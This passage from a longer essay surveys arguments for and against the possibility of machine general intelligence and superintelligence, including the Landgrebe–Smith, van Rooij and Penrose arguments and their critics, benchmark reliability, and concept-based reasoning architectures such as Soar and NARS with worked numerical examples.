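### One day or 3,000 years

If the argument for universality succeeds, it rules out only superiority in kind. A machine could still be any amount faster or more accurate than people, and could still meet the DeepMind bar.

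Suppose two universal reasoners, Swift and Slow, are identical except that Swift thinks 1.1 million times faster. A problem that takes Swift a day takes Slow 3,000 years. If the problem is how to stop a disease that will destroy the world's wheat in two years, and solving it takes only thought, Swift will have the answer in a day, but Slow will have done less than 0.1% of the work when the wheat dies.

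More time might not help if Slow is mortal. Suppose Slow works for 40 years and then leaves notes to an equally slow successor, who does the same, and so on. Each successor needs one year to master every ten years' worth of earlier progress. Once the total reaches 200 years' worth, the next successor spends 20 years studying and has 20 left for new work. At 360 years, studying takes 36 years and leaves four. The total approaches 400 years' worth but never reaches it, so they never solve the problem, although any one of them could have with a long enough life.

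Human scientists avoid this trap by dividing problems among specialists and condensing old results so students can learn them quickly. If neither is possible for a problem, the difference in speed alone determines whether anyone ever solves it.

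## Arguments that machines cannot reach general intelligence

A machine that cannot match human general intelligence cannot far exceed it, so a proof that AGI is impossible would also rule out strong superintelligence. The best-known attempts at such a proof claim either that nobody can model a mind well enough to reproduce what it does, or that no machine can learn human behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time.

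### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case they made in a 2022 book with nearly the same title. The argument has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
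3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer, however fast, can reproduce the behaviour of a human mind.

A complex system, in the technical sense used here, never settles into equilibrium, changes as it develops and behaves differently in different contexts. Conversation is one of their examples, because each remark creates a new context and the speakers' intentions shift as they talk. A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex, because equations can predict what it will do.

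The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters. Each round of a game multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who gets each result equally often loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, a few enormous winners raise the expected amount after 100 rounds to about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

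Machine learning depends on a related kind of regularity. A developer trains a network on a sample of cases and expects it to do well on new cases because they come from the same source. If later cases are unlike any in the sample, good results in training don't guarantee good results on them. Landgrebe and Smith think that human life produces such cases all the time, so no sample of it is ever adequate.

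A machine may still succeed without a guarantee. A network trained on one hospital's X-rays may do well or badly at another hospital, and the only way to find out is to test it. Non-ergodic processes can also be easy to model. Anyone who watches Peters' game long enough can work out its rule, although hardly any player's money follows the average. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems, unlike this simple game, lack recurring patterns. But if those systems had no patterns at all, people could not cope with them either.

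Landgrebe and Smith say that people do cope, because the brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. They add that much of this ability is unconscious practical skill, for which nobody could ever supply training data. But a robot might gather its own data by practising, as a child does, and they do not identify anything the brain does in responding to new situations that a machine could not do.

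Some defenders of AI appeal to the theorem that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from what people perceive to what they do, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that the theorem does not show that training would find this network. They also doubt that behaviour is a fixed function, since the same person may respond differently to the same input tomorrow. Including the person's past in the input would remove that doubt but make the function much harder to learn.

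### The evidence from benchmarks

Other defenders point to AI systems' rising scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of these scores are unreliable. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software, and the best models scored close to 80%. OpenAI then examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the answers were in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026.

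A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that is not public. When it came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks are also longer and harder, which explains some of the gap. They see the wider problem as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one.

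These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but some of the faulty SWE-bench problems rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that bad benchmarks cannot show that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail on material absent from their training data. The AI proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against this, because the models could not have copied solutions that nobody had yet found. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike conversation or politics, but that would narrow their claim to one about which subjects machines can master.

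### Practical difficulty and impossibility

The computer scientist William Rapaport replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), distinguishing two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody knows a method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. Turing's proof about the halting problem establishes the second, stronger kind of impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible in this stronger sense, but they give no comparable proof and argue only that no existing type of model is good enough.

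Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that a better type would require a discovery even greater than calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled this out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, and that the pessimism of great physicists is not a proof. He also points out that a complex systems textbook cited by Landgrebe and Smith describes such systems as algorithmic.

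In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that their thesis is compatible with simulating a brain in principle. They assert the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models", which is a claim about what people can build, not about what logic or physics allows. Yet they conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

Rapaport's other main reply is that AGI may not need a perfect model of a brain. The book assumes that emulating the brain in software is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. Rapaport uses "emulate" to mean copying the steps that produce a result, and "simulate" to mean getting the same result by any method. Most AI researchers only want the results. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly although we still don't understand feathers.

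An AGI also only has to be about as capable as people, and people make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. No human driver is that reliable, and Rapaport suggests asking instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

Incomplete models can even be better than complete ones. A hot-air balloonist who knew the position of every atom in the balloon would have far too much information to fly it. Rapaport cites Pei Wang, the designer of NARS, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, working from an incomplete model is part of intelligence.

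In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that a partial model will not be enough. Drugs and brain diseases can badly impair thinking even though they disturb only some of the brain's processes, so they infer that intelligence requires the whole system. But this shows only that a brain needs its parts. A machine might think without them, just as aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds need.

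Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The comparison is a fair criticism of their logic, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build AGI, which Rapaport himself treats as an open research problem.

### Learning human behaviour from data

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that a suitable model can be obtained. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so that a suitable program exists. The paper claims to prove that finding this program by learning from human behaviour is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast to be feasible as situations become more complex.

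Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as needed of situations and what people do in them. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in that situation. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin. If 3 of 100 possible replies to a question are human-like, a random choice succeeds 3% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

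Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can use any present or future learning method, and a good enough program certainly exists. Ingenia also needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so it has no fast method if, as most experts believe, no NP-hard problem has one.

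Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new strings.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats coin-tossing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

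For instance, if the best program labels 700 of 1,000 new strings correctly, the labels almost certainly follow a rule. The whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but no fast method for that problem exists, so Ingenia's learning method cannot exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because fitting the pieces together would be intractable too. The press announcement was bolder than the paper. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, van Rooij calls AGI "impossible" and Guest says that there will never be enough computing power to create it with machine learning.

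### The assumption that carries the proof

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in the first step of this procedure. The strings and labels can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, while Ingenia's examples come from people. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on arbitrary strings, and so be no use for solving Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works only if the method has to succeed whatever pattern the data follow.

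The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists already believed. Human behaviour is much more regular than those patterns need to be. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. Similarly, many individual 3-SAT problems are easy even though 3-SAT is NP-hard.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument would also make it intractable to learn tasks that machines have already learned. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, every step of the proof stays the same, so learning to label those photographs should be intractable. But neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. The proof would also make intractable the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

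van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the proof an underestimate of the real difficulty. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by requiring success on arbitrary data. The result is therefore not a minimum for the difficulty of learning from real people.

One way to repair the proof would be to find human behaviour that no fast method can learn. Encrypting messages with a secret random key is one candidate, because no learner without the key can predict the result. But no person without the key could predict it either, so this hardly counts against machine intelligence. Complicated procedures are another candidate, but people usually carry them out with pen and paper, and a learner given the written steps might learn them much more easily.

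A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. No one has proved that an equally suitable design for general intelligence doesn't exist, though perhaps nobody will find one. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines *can* learn to be human-like.

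The theorem has little bearing on superintelligence for two further reasons. First, it sets a very low target, and language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in simple situations, but NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows and doesn't establish how complex a situation must be before learning fails. Second, the theorem is about imitating people, while a superintelligence has to solve problems better than people do. A chess program can beat everyone without choosing human-like moves.

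### Simulating a brain

The main argument that machine intelligence is possible in principle comes from physics:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. The laws of physics determine how its state changes over time.
3. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as we like.
4. Therefore a computer could simulate a brain, and so do whatever a brain does.

In quantum mechanics, U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) gives the change in an isolated system over a time t, where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy. Someone who knew the brain's H and present state could in principle calculate its later states. The third step is a principle that David Deutsch proposed in 1985, in which a quantum computer does the simulating.

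Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody could obtain the information the simulation needs, which would have to include the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy. This is a strong objection to building an AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to simulating neurons, which might need far less detail. It does not affect the claim that such a machine is physically possible.

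They also say that an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and could not forecast an open environment. But a living person also follows only one course of events and cannot forecast everything. If a simulation responded to the world as well as that person does, it would have general intelligence.

The third premise is the weakest, because nobody has proved that computers can simulate every physical process. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) explains why many physicists believe they can. Quantum mechanics seems to underlie everything in nature, and quantum computers can simulate any quantum system. Ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, though they may take exponentially longer. This is good evidence, but physics is incomplete, and a future theory could include a process that no computer can simulate.

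Roger Penrose thinks that the brain uses a process no computer can simulate. He set out his case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), starting from Gödel's theorem. Suppose that a program captured every method by which mathematicians establish truths. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that such a program could not prove. Penrose argues that mathematicians could see that the statement is true, so the program would not have captured all their methods. Since he accepts that the brain is physical, he concludes that physics must include a process of this kind, and he looks for it in the way gravity might affect quantum states.

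The usual reply is that mathematicians can see that the statement is true only if they know that the program is consistent. Nobody could easily know this about a program as complicated as a human mind, and people's beliefs are often inconsistent. A machine can also prove the weaker claim that the statement is true *if* the program is consistent. Penrose's argument therefore gives little reason to reject the third premise. Even if he were right, engineers might build a device that used the same physics as the brain.

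### Recognising a superintelligence

Another argument from the theory of computation concerns identifying intelligent machines rather than building them. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the halting problem. If a property depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues inferred in 2021 that no general test could determine whether a machine is intelligent, or whether it is safely contained.

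Fox accepts Rice's theorem but doubts that it applies to intelligence. If two chatbots gave identical answers, but one took a second and the other took a year, we would probably not call them equally intelligent. Intelligence therefore seems to depend on running time as well as on outputs. Fox proves that any trait with a limit on running time falls outside the theorem, as long as some machines have it. This doesn't mean that a general test for intelligence exists, because only some traits that depend on how a machine works are decidable, such as how many internal states it has. The question remains open until someone defines intelligence precisely.

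A proof that no general test for superintelligence exists would not show that superintelligence is impossible. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every program whether it plays perfect tic-tac-toe. Yet a student can write a program that plays perfectly and verify it by checking every possible game. The theorem rules out only a test that works on all programs, so a program with a given property can still exist, and can sometimes be proved to have it.

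Fox thinks superintelligent machines are almost surely possible if AGI is. Machines would level off at human ability overall only if people kept an advantage somewhere to balance each one that machines gained. Fox thinks the idea that they would becomes harder to defend each time machines overtake people in another field.

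## How a concept-based reasoning system works

If a machine can be generally intelligent, someone still has to find a design for it. In 1976 Newell and the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed that being a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for "general intelligent action".

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

A physical symbol system is any machine or organism that stores distinct patterns, called symbols, and combines them into expressions. It has processes that create, change, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression can stand for an object, a fact (such as Anna being Ben's mother) or a procedure that the system can carry out.

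"Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system with the right programs could act with general intelligence, without any further ingredient. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, must be a symbol system. Either claim could be false while the other is true. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* quotes Newell and Simon's explanation that "general intelligent action" has the same scope as human action. Their hypothesis therefore does not cover minds above the human level.

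Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as a generalisation from evidence, not a theorem. Their evidence for sufficiency was that symbol systems can carry out any computation and that symbolic AI programs had succeeded. Their evidence for necessity was that people appeared to be symbol systems and that rivals such as neural networks had achieved far less.

*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) explains how the later success of neural networks weakened both claims. Numerical methods now work better for many tasks, so the record of purely symbolic programs is no longer good evidence that symbols are enough. A symbol system can imitate numerical processing, but it may be too slow if a mind needs symbolic and numerical processing to run at the same speed. Networks might also achieve general intelligence without classical symbols.

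Rosenbloom responds by redefining a symbol as an atom, something that differs from other atoms and does not divide into them. A symbol may stand for something or combine with other symbols, but it doesn't have to. A hybrid symbol also has a number attached. Rosenbloom's new hypothesis is that hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. A neural network counts as a hybrid symbol system because each unit is an atom and its level of activation is the attached number.

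This revision fits the evidence but gives a designer much less guidance. A generally intelligent neural network might have refuted the original hypothesis but would confirm the new one. Almost any computer program contains distinct, indivisible elements, so the new hypothesis gives little reason to prefer one design to another.

### Soar's decision cycle

Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, is the classic symbolic architecture. It keeps a description of the current situation in working memory and much of its long-term knowledge in if-then rules. It then repeats a short cycle:

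1. New input enters working memory.
2. All the rules that match the situation take effect at once. Some add conclusions, some propose actions and some express preferences between actions.
3. A fixed procedure uses the preferences to choose one action.
4. Further rules carry out the action.

Sometimes the preferences do not determine a choice. For example, a robot at a junction may have rules that propose turning left and turning right, but none that favours either. In Soar, this is an impasse, and resolving it becomes a new goal. The robot might simulate each route and find that only the left one leads to the exit. Soar then stores a new rule that favours turning left in that situation, a process called chunking. The next time the robot reaches the junction, it turns left without simulating the routes again.

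Soar applies rules to do routine work and adds new rules through chunking. In *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, Wang (2021) classifies Soar as an integrated system because it has separate mechanisms for reasoning and learning that work together. NARS uses one process for both. It reasons by drawing conclusions, and it learns by storing them, since each stored conclusion changes what it can infer later.

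### Intelligence as adaptation

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, a definition Rapaport cited against Landgrebe and Smith. Adaptation means changing in response to experience. Knowledge is insufficient when a problem is new and no known method is certain to solve it. Resources are insufficient when there is too little time or memory to consider everything relevant. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger is short of both knowledge and time, since the patient's history is missing and waiting for it could be fatal.

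*A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) requires a system of this kind to have finite processing capacity, work in real time, accept unexpected tasks and learn from experience. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order is useful but not intelligent by this definition. It has a method that always works, needs no information beyond the list and learns nothing from sorting it. AIXI does not meet the definition either, because it has unlimited computing power.

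The definition also changes what counts as rational. A conclusion is rational if it is the best one the system can reach with its evidence and computing time, even if it later proves wrong. The doctor's choice of treatment can therefore be rational even if the patient dies.

Wang offers this as a working definition to guide research, not as a summary of how people use the word. He borrows four tests for such a definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: it should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. The definition separates people from sorting programs well. But people also judge intelligence partly by success, and two systems could adapt under the same shortages with very different results. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would better match how we talk about animals and human experts.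 The DeepMind bar also measures success, so a machine could be strongly superintelligent whether or not it met Wang's definition.

### How NARS stores what it learns

The basic statement in NARS links two terms. "Robin → bird" means that robins are a kind of bird, or more exactly that NARS can treat a robin as a bird. Each term names a concept, a node in the system's memory. The concept "bird" contains the system's beliefs, desires and unfinished tasks involving birds. A task can be a judgement to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve.

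No belief is certain, so each one has two numbers. Wang (2012) defines them as

frequency: f = w⁺/w

confidence: c = w/(w + k)

Here w is the total amount of evidence about the statement, w⁺ is the amount in its favour, and k is a constant.

In the simplest case, a kind of bird counts as evidence for "birds are fliers" if it is also a flier, and a property of fliers counts as evidence for it if birds share that property. Suppose the system has information about robins, eagles, swans and penguins, and the only property of fliers it has stored is having wings. Robins, eagles, swans and wings count in favour, while penguins count against. So w⁺ is 4, w is 5 and the frequency is 0.8. With k = 1, the value Wang uses in his examples, the confidence is 5/6, or about 0.83.

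Confidence measures how stable the frequency would be under new evidence. One more unit of evidence would move the frequency in this example to 5/6 if it was favourable and 4/6 if it was not. These figures differ by 1/6, which is 1 minus the confidence. With a larger k, the same evidence would give less confidence. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and thinks its best value is hard, perhaps impossible, to find.

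Two numbers are useful because a single percentage does not show how much evidence supports it. If one coin lands heads in 3 of 4 tosses and another in 750 of 1,000, "this coin lands heads" has a frequency of 0.75 for both, but a confidence of 0.8 for the first and 0.999 for the second. High confidence does not guarantee truth, because a thousand misleading reports would also produce a belief that was hard to change.

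One unit of evidence gives a confidence of 0.5, nine units give 0.9, and 99 units give 0.99. No finite amount gives 1, so NARS has no axioms, which are statements whose truth is permanently fixed. This is why Wang calls it "non-axiomatic".

### Drawing conclusions from uncertain beliefs

Wang's 2021 paper includes a worked example about a bird called Tweety. Every premise in the table has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9.

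| Type of inference | Premises | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Robins are birds. Birds are animals. | Robins are animals. | 0.81 |
| Induction | Tweety is a robin. Tweety is yellow. | Robins are yellow. | 0.45 |
| Abduction | Goldfinches are yellow. Tweety is yellow. | Tweety is a goldfinch. | 0.45 |

In deduction, when both premises have a frequency of 1, the conclusion's confidence is the product of their confidences. Here that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Adding the fact that Tweety is a robin gives "Tweety is an animal" with a confidence of 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Confidence falls as the chain gets longer, so a conclusion that depends on eight such facts has a confidence of about 0.43.

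Induction generalises from a case. Tweety provides at most one unit of evidence that robins are yellow, and NARS reduces this to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units because the premises are uncertain. The confidence is therefore

c = 0.81/(0.81 + 1) ≈ 0.45

Even if the premises were certain, the confidence would be only 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Abduction, which looks for an explanation, gets the same confidence in this example. Traditional logic treats induction and abduction as invalid because they can lead from true premises to false conclusions, but NARS accepts both as weak evidence.

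Now suppose that another robin, Pip, is also yellow. If the information about Pip comes from separate observations, NARS can pool the two bodies of evidence. This step is called revision, and it adds amounts of evidence, not confidences:

w = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62

c = 1.62/(1.62 + 1) ≈ 0.62

Revision is valid only if the two bodies of evidence do not overlap. Otherwise the system could count the same observation repeatedly and become almost certain that all robins are yellow.

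If a third robin were not yellow, it would add 0.81 units of negative evidence. The frequency would fall from 1 to 1.62/2.43, or about 0.67, so the system would have less reason to expect the next robin to be yellow. The confidence would rise to 2.43/3.43, or about 0.71, because the system would have more evidence about the colour of robins.

The same observation of Tweety supports "yellow things are robins", again with a confidence of 0.45. A yellow canary would count against that statement but not against "robins are yellow", so with more experience the system would come to judge the two statements differently.

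Wang then adds a report that Tweety is not an animal, with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.9. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that Tweety is an animal, which had a confidence of 0.73. To combine them, NARS converts each confidence into an amount of evidence using w = kc/(1 − c). The report provides 9 units of negative evidence, and the earlier conclusion provides about 2.7 units of positive evidence. Together they give a frequency of 2.7/11.7, or 0.23, and a confidence of 0.92. The contradiction also lowers the frequency of the three facts behind the earlier conclusion, but not their confidence. "Birds are animals" and "Tweety is a robin" each fall from 1 to 0.93, and "robins are birds" falls to 0.96.

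This kind of logic can recover from mistakes, but its first guesses may be poor. From the single observation of Tweety, NARS also derives "birds are yellow" with a confidence of 0.42 and "animals are yellow" with a confidence of 0.40, only slightly below the 0.45 for robins. A person would find the claim about all animals much less plausible, because people have seen thousands of animals that aren't yellow. NARS needs similar experience before it assigns clearly different numbers to sensible and silly generalisations.

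More complex statements follow the same principles. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, lists nine levels of the logic. The first two cover statements like those about Tweety, and the next two add sets and other combinations of terms. Levels five and six add "if-then" statements and variables, and levels seven and eight add time, actions and goals. For example, NARS can derive the goal of pressing a switch from the goal of having the light on and the belief that pressing the switch turns it on. The ninth level covers how the system monitors itself.

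### The working cycle

These rules determine what follows from a pair of statements, but not which pair to consider. NARS repeats one cycle until someone stops it:

1. Select a concept from memory.
2. Select a task and a belief from that concept.
3. Apply every rule that fits the pair, which may produce new judgements, questions or goals.
4. Adjust the priorities of the concepts, tasks and beliefs.
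5. Store the most promising results, so that later cycles can use them.

If the question is whether robins are animals, NARS might select the concept "animal" and combine the question with the belief that birds are animals. This produces a simpler question, whether robins are birds. In a later cycle, the system may select "bird", find the belief that robins are birds and deduce the answer.

Grouping beliefs by concept greatly reduces the number of pairs a reasoning system has to consider. A memory of 10,000 beliefs, each linking two of 1,000 concepts, contains about 50 million pairs of beliefs, but two beliefs usually lead to a conclusion only if they share a concept. If the beliefs are spread evenly, each concept appears in 20 of them, which form 190 pairs. That leaves 190,000 pairs for all 1,000 concepts, less than half a per cent of the total.

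*Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (Yun, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes how NARS stores concepts in a "bag" and draws from it at random, favouring those with higher priority. If the chances were proportional to priority, three concepts with priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would be drawn in 60%, 30% and 10% of cycles. Always taking the highest-priority concept would be simpler, but a low-priority one might then never be chosen, even if it contained the fact NARS needed.

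NARS has no fixed point at which it finishes a problem. It can report its best answer so far and replace it if later cycles find a better one. Given the same question twice, it may follow different paths and reach different answers, because its beliefs and priorities have changed in the meantime.

Wang concludes that a problem in NARS has no fixed computational complexity. NARS is still subject to the mathematical limits on computing, because each cycle follows an ordinary algorithm. No way of choosing priorities can solve the halting problem. On an NP-hard problem, NARS avoids an impossibly long search by giving up the guarantee of a correct answer. This is often a sensible trade-off, but the quality of the answers depends on the priorities, which act as heuristics and are harder to get right than the calculations of evidence.

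### How concepts form and change

*NARS as an AGI* lists three ways a new concept can appear. It can arrive in the input, as when someone first tells the system about goldfinches. The system can also build it from existing concepts. For example, from "Tweety is yellow" and "Tweety is a bird", NARS can form the concept "yellow bird" and conclude with a confidence of 0.73 that Tweety is one. Lastly, an existing concept can change so much that it is effectively new.

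Most combinations will be useless, and the system cannot predict which ones will be useful. In NARS, new concepts compete for processing time. If "yellow bird" keeps helping to answer questions, its priority stays high. If not, NARS eventually forgets it. *A General Theory of Intelligence* rejects the alternative of generating every possible concept and keeping those that pass a fixed test, because no system has the knowledge or resources for that.

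A concept may take a long time to develop before it becomes useful. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for over two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages. A system that forgot ideas quickly might lose its best ones, but it would run out of memory if it kept everything. People face the same trade-off, though writing lets them keep an idea that nobody is currently using.

### Neither symbolic nor subsymbolic

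*Concept-Centered Knowledge Representation*, a 2025 paper by Wang and the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson, calls this design a "middle-out" approach. In the list *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang summarizes the paper's message as "NARS is neither symbolic nor subsymbolic". A subsymbolic system is one whose individual parts have no meaning of their own, such as a neural network in which a concept is a pattern across many units.

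In a traditional symbolic system, a symbol stands for something in the outside world, and a programmer usually decides what. According to *Concept-Centered Representation* (Wang, Hammer and Johansson, 2022), a NARS concept has an internal identifier but does not represent an external object. Its meaning comes from its relations with other concepts in the system's experience. Wang applies the same approach to truth in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*. Replacing the word "bird" with "T52" throughout the system's memory would not affect its inferences, but learning that birds lay eggs would slightly change the concept's meaning.

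This distinguishes NARS from a program with a fixed dictionary, but it does not by itself answer Searle's argument about the man who follows a Chinese rulebook. If a NARS system received only typed sentences, its concept of yellow would consist entirely of relations with other words. Wang's design allows for cameras, robot arms and other devices that would connect concepts to sensations and actions. How much the concepts meant would then depend on how rich the system's experience was.

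NARS is still symbolic by the definition used here. Its terms are separate items that combine into statements according to a grammar, and its rules apply to the form of those statements, whatever the terms mean. A person can, at least in principle, trace a conclusion back to its premises, as with Tweety. In Rosenbloom's terms, NARS is a hybrid symbol system because its statements have numbers attached. The label "neither" fits its account of meaning better than it fits how the system works.

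The grammar, the inference rules and the control mechanism are also built in, while the system learns its concepts, beliefs and skills. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (Wang, Liu and Dougherty, 2018) relies on this division to argue that intelligence has a limit not far above the human level.

### Concepts made of features

Peter Voss, of the company Aigo.ai, and the computer scientist Mlađan Jovanović also centre their design on concepts, but build them from measurements. In *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), a concept is a vector, a list of numbers in which each number describes a known feature. The features of a bouncing ball, for example, include its speed, height and number of bounces per second.

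Concepts form in stages. The senses supply features, which the system stores as a percept, the record of one thing it has perceived. It combines percepts of the same animal into an individual, such as Rover, then groups Rover with similar individuals under "dog", and groups dogs with other creatures under "animal". If Rover is 60 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, and another dog is 55 centimetres tall and weighs 25 kilograms, their features are close enough for the system to group them together. A horse would differ greatly in height and weight, but would still share enough features to count as an animal.

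In this system, a concept's features ground it by connecting it to the world. Voss and Jovanović do not think grounding requires humanlike senses. They point to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who could hardly move, as people who made outstanding intellectual contributions. They think a computer's screen, text or sound, and control of a mouse and keyboard could be enough for AGI. But Keller could learn through touch, and Hawking was able-bodied for his first two decades, so neither is a clear example of a mind with so little contact with the world.

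Concepts are linked in a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things, ideas and actions and whose links are the relations between them. The graph serves as long-term memory, and its currently active parts serve as short-term memory. Reasoning, learning and perception all read and change the same graph. Voss and Jovanović therefore reject designs made of separate modules, and they built their own graph software because a standard database was too slow. In their test, a million searches took 0.4 seconds in their graph and more than 12 minutes in the database.

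| | NARS | Voss and Jovanović's design |
|---|---|---|
| What a concept contains | Beliefs, desires and tasks | Measured features and links |
| Source of its meaning | Experienced relations with other concepts | Features of real things, and relations |
| How new concepts form | Input, combination and gradual change | Grouping things with similar features |
| How it handles uncertainty | Frequency and confidence | No published formula |

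Large language models also represent words as vectors, but Voss and Jovanović see three weaknesses in this approach. The numbers reflect which words occur together rather than the features of real things, every vector has the same length, and the model does not update its vectors while people use it. The third criticism is the strongest, because a system that cannot store what it learns must learn it again. The equal lengths matter less, since a network can give little weight to numbers that are irrelevant to a concept.

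The design was incomplete when the paper was written. The working version had a fast graph and could learn facts from conversation, but it no longer accepted images or had built-in support for feature vectors. The ability to form abstract concepts was still only planned, and programmers had written many functions as fixed rules. The paper explains why grouping by similarity should lead to abstraction, but gives no procedure for deciding which features matter. Deciding this is hard. For example, a whale resembles a shark in shape and habitat but is a mammal, like dogs and horses.

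A neural network can learn features that would otherwise be chosen by hand. In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu propose agents with concepts for objects, relations and actions, which connect to what the agent senses and does. Each concept has a type that governs how it combines with others. "Red" applies to one object and "left of" to two, so an agent that has learned both can understand "the red object left of the cube" without having met that phrase before. Voss has moved in a similar direction, at least in name, calling Aigo's design an Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*.

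## What a concept-based architecture implies about a ceiling

In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Pei Wang, Kai Liu and Quinn Dougherty argue that machines could become far more capable than people without becoming much more intelligent. They base this argument on the division in NARS between built-in mechanism and learned knowledge.

### Intelligence as the power to learn

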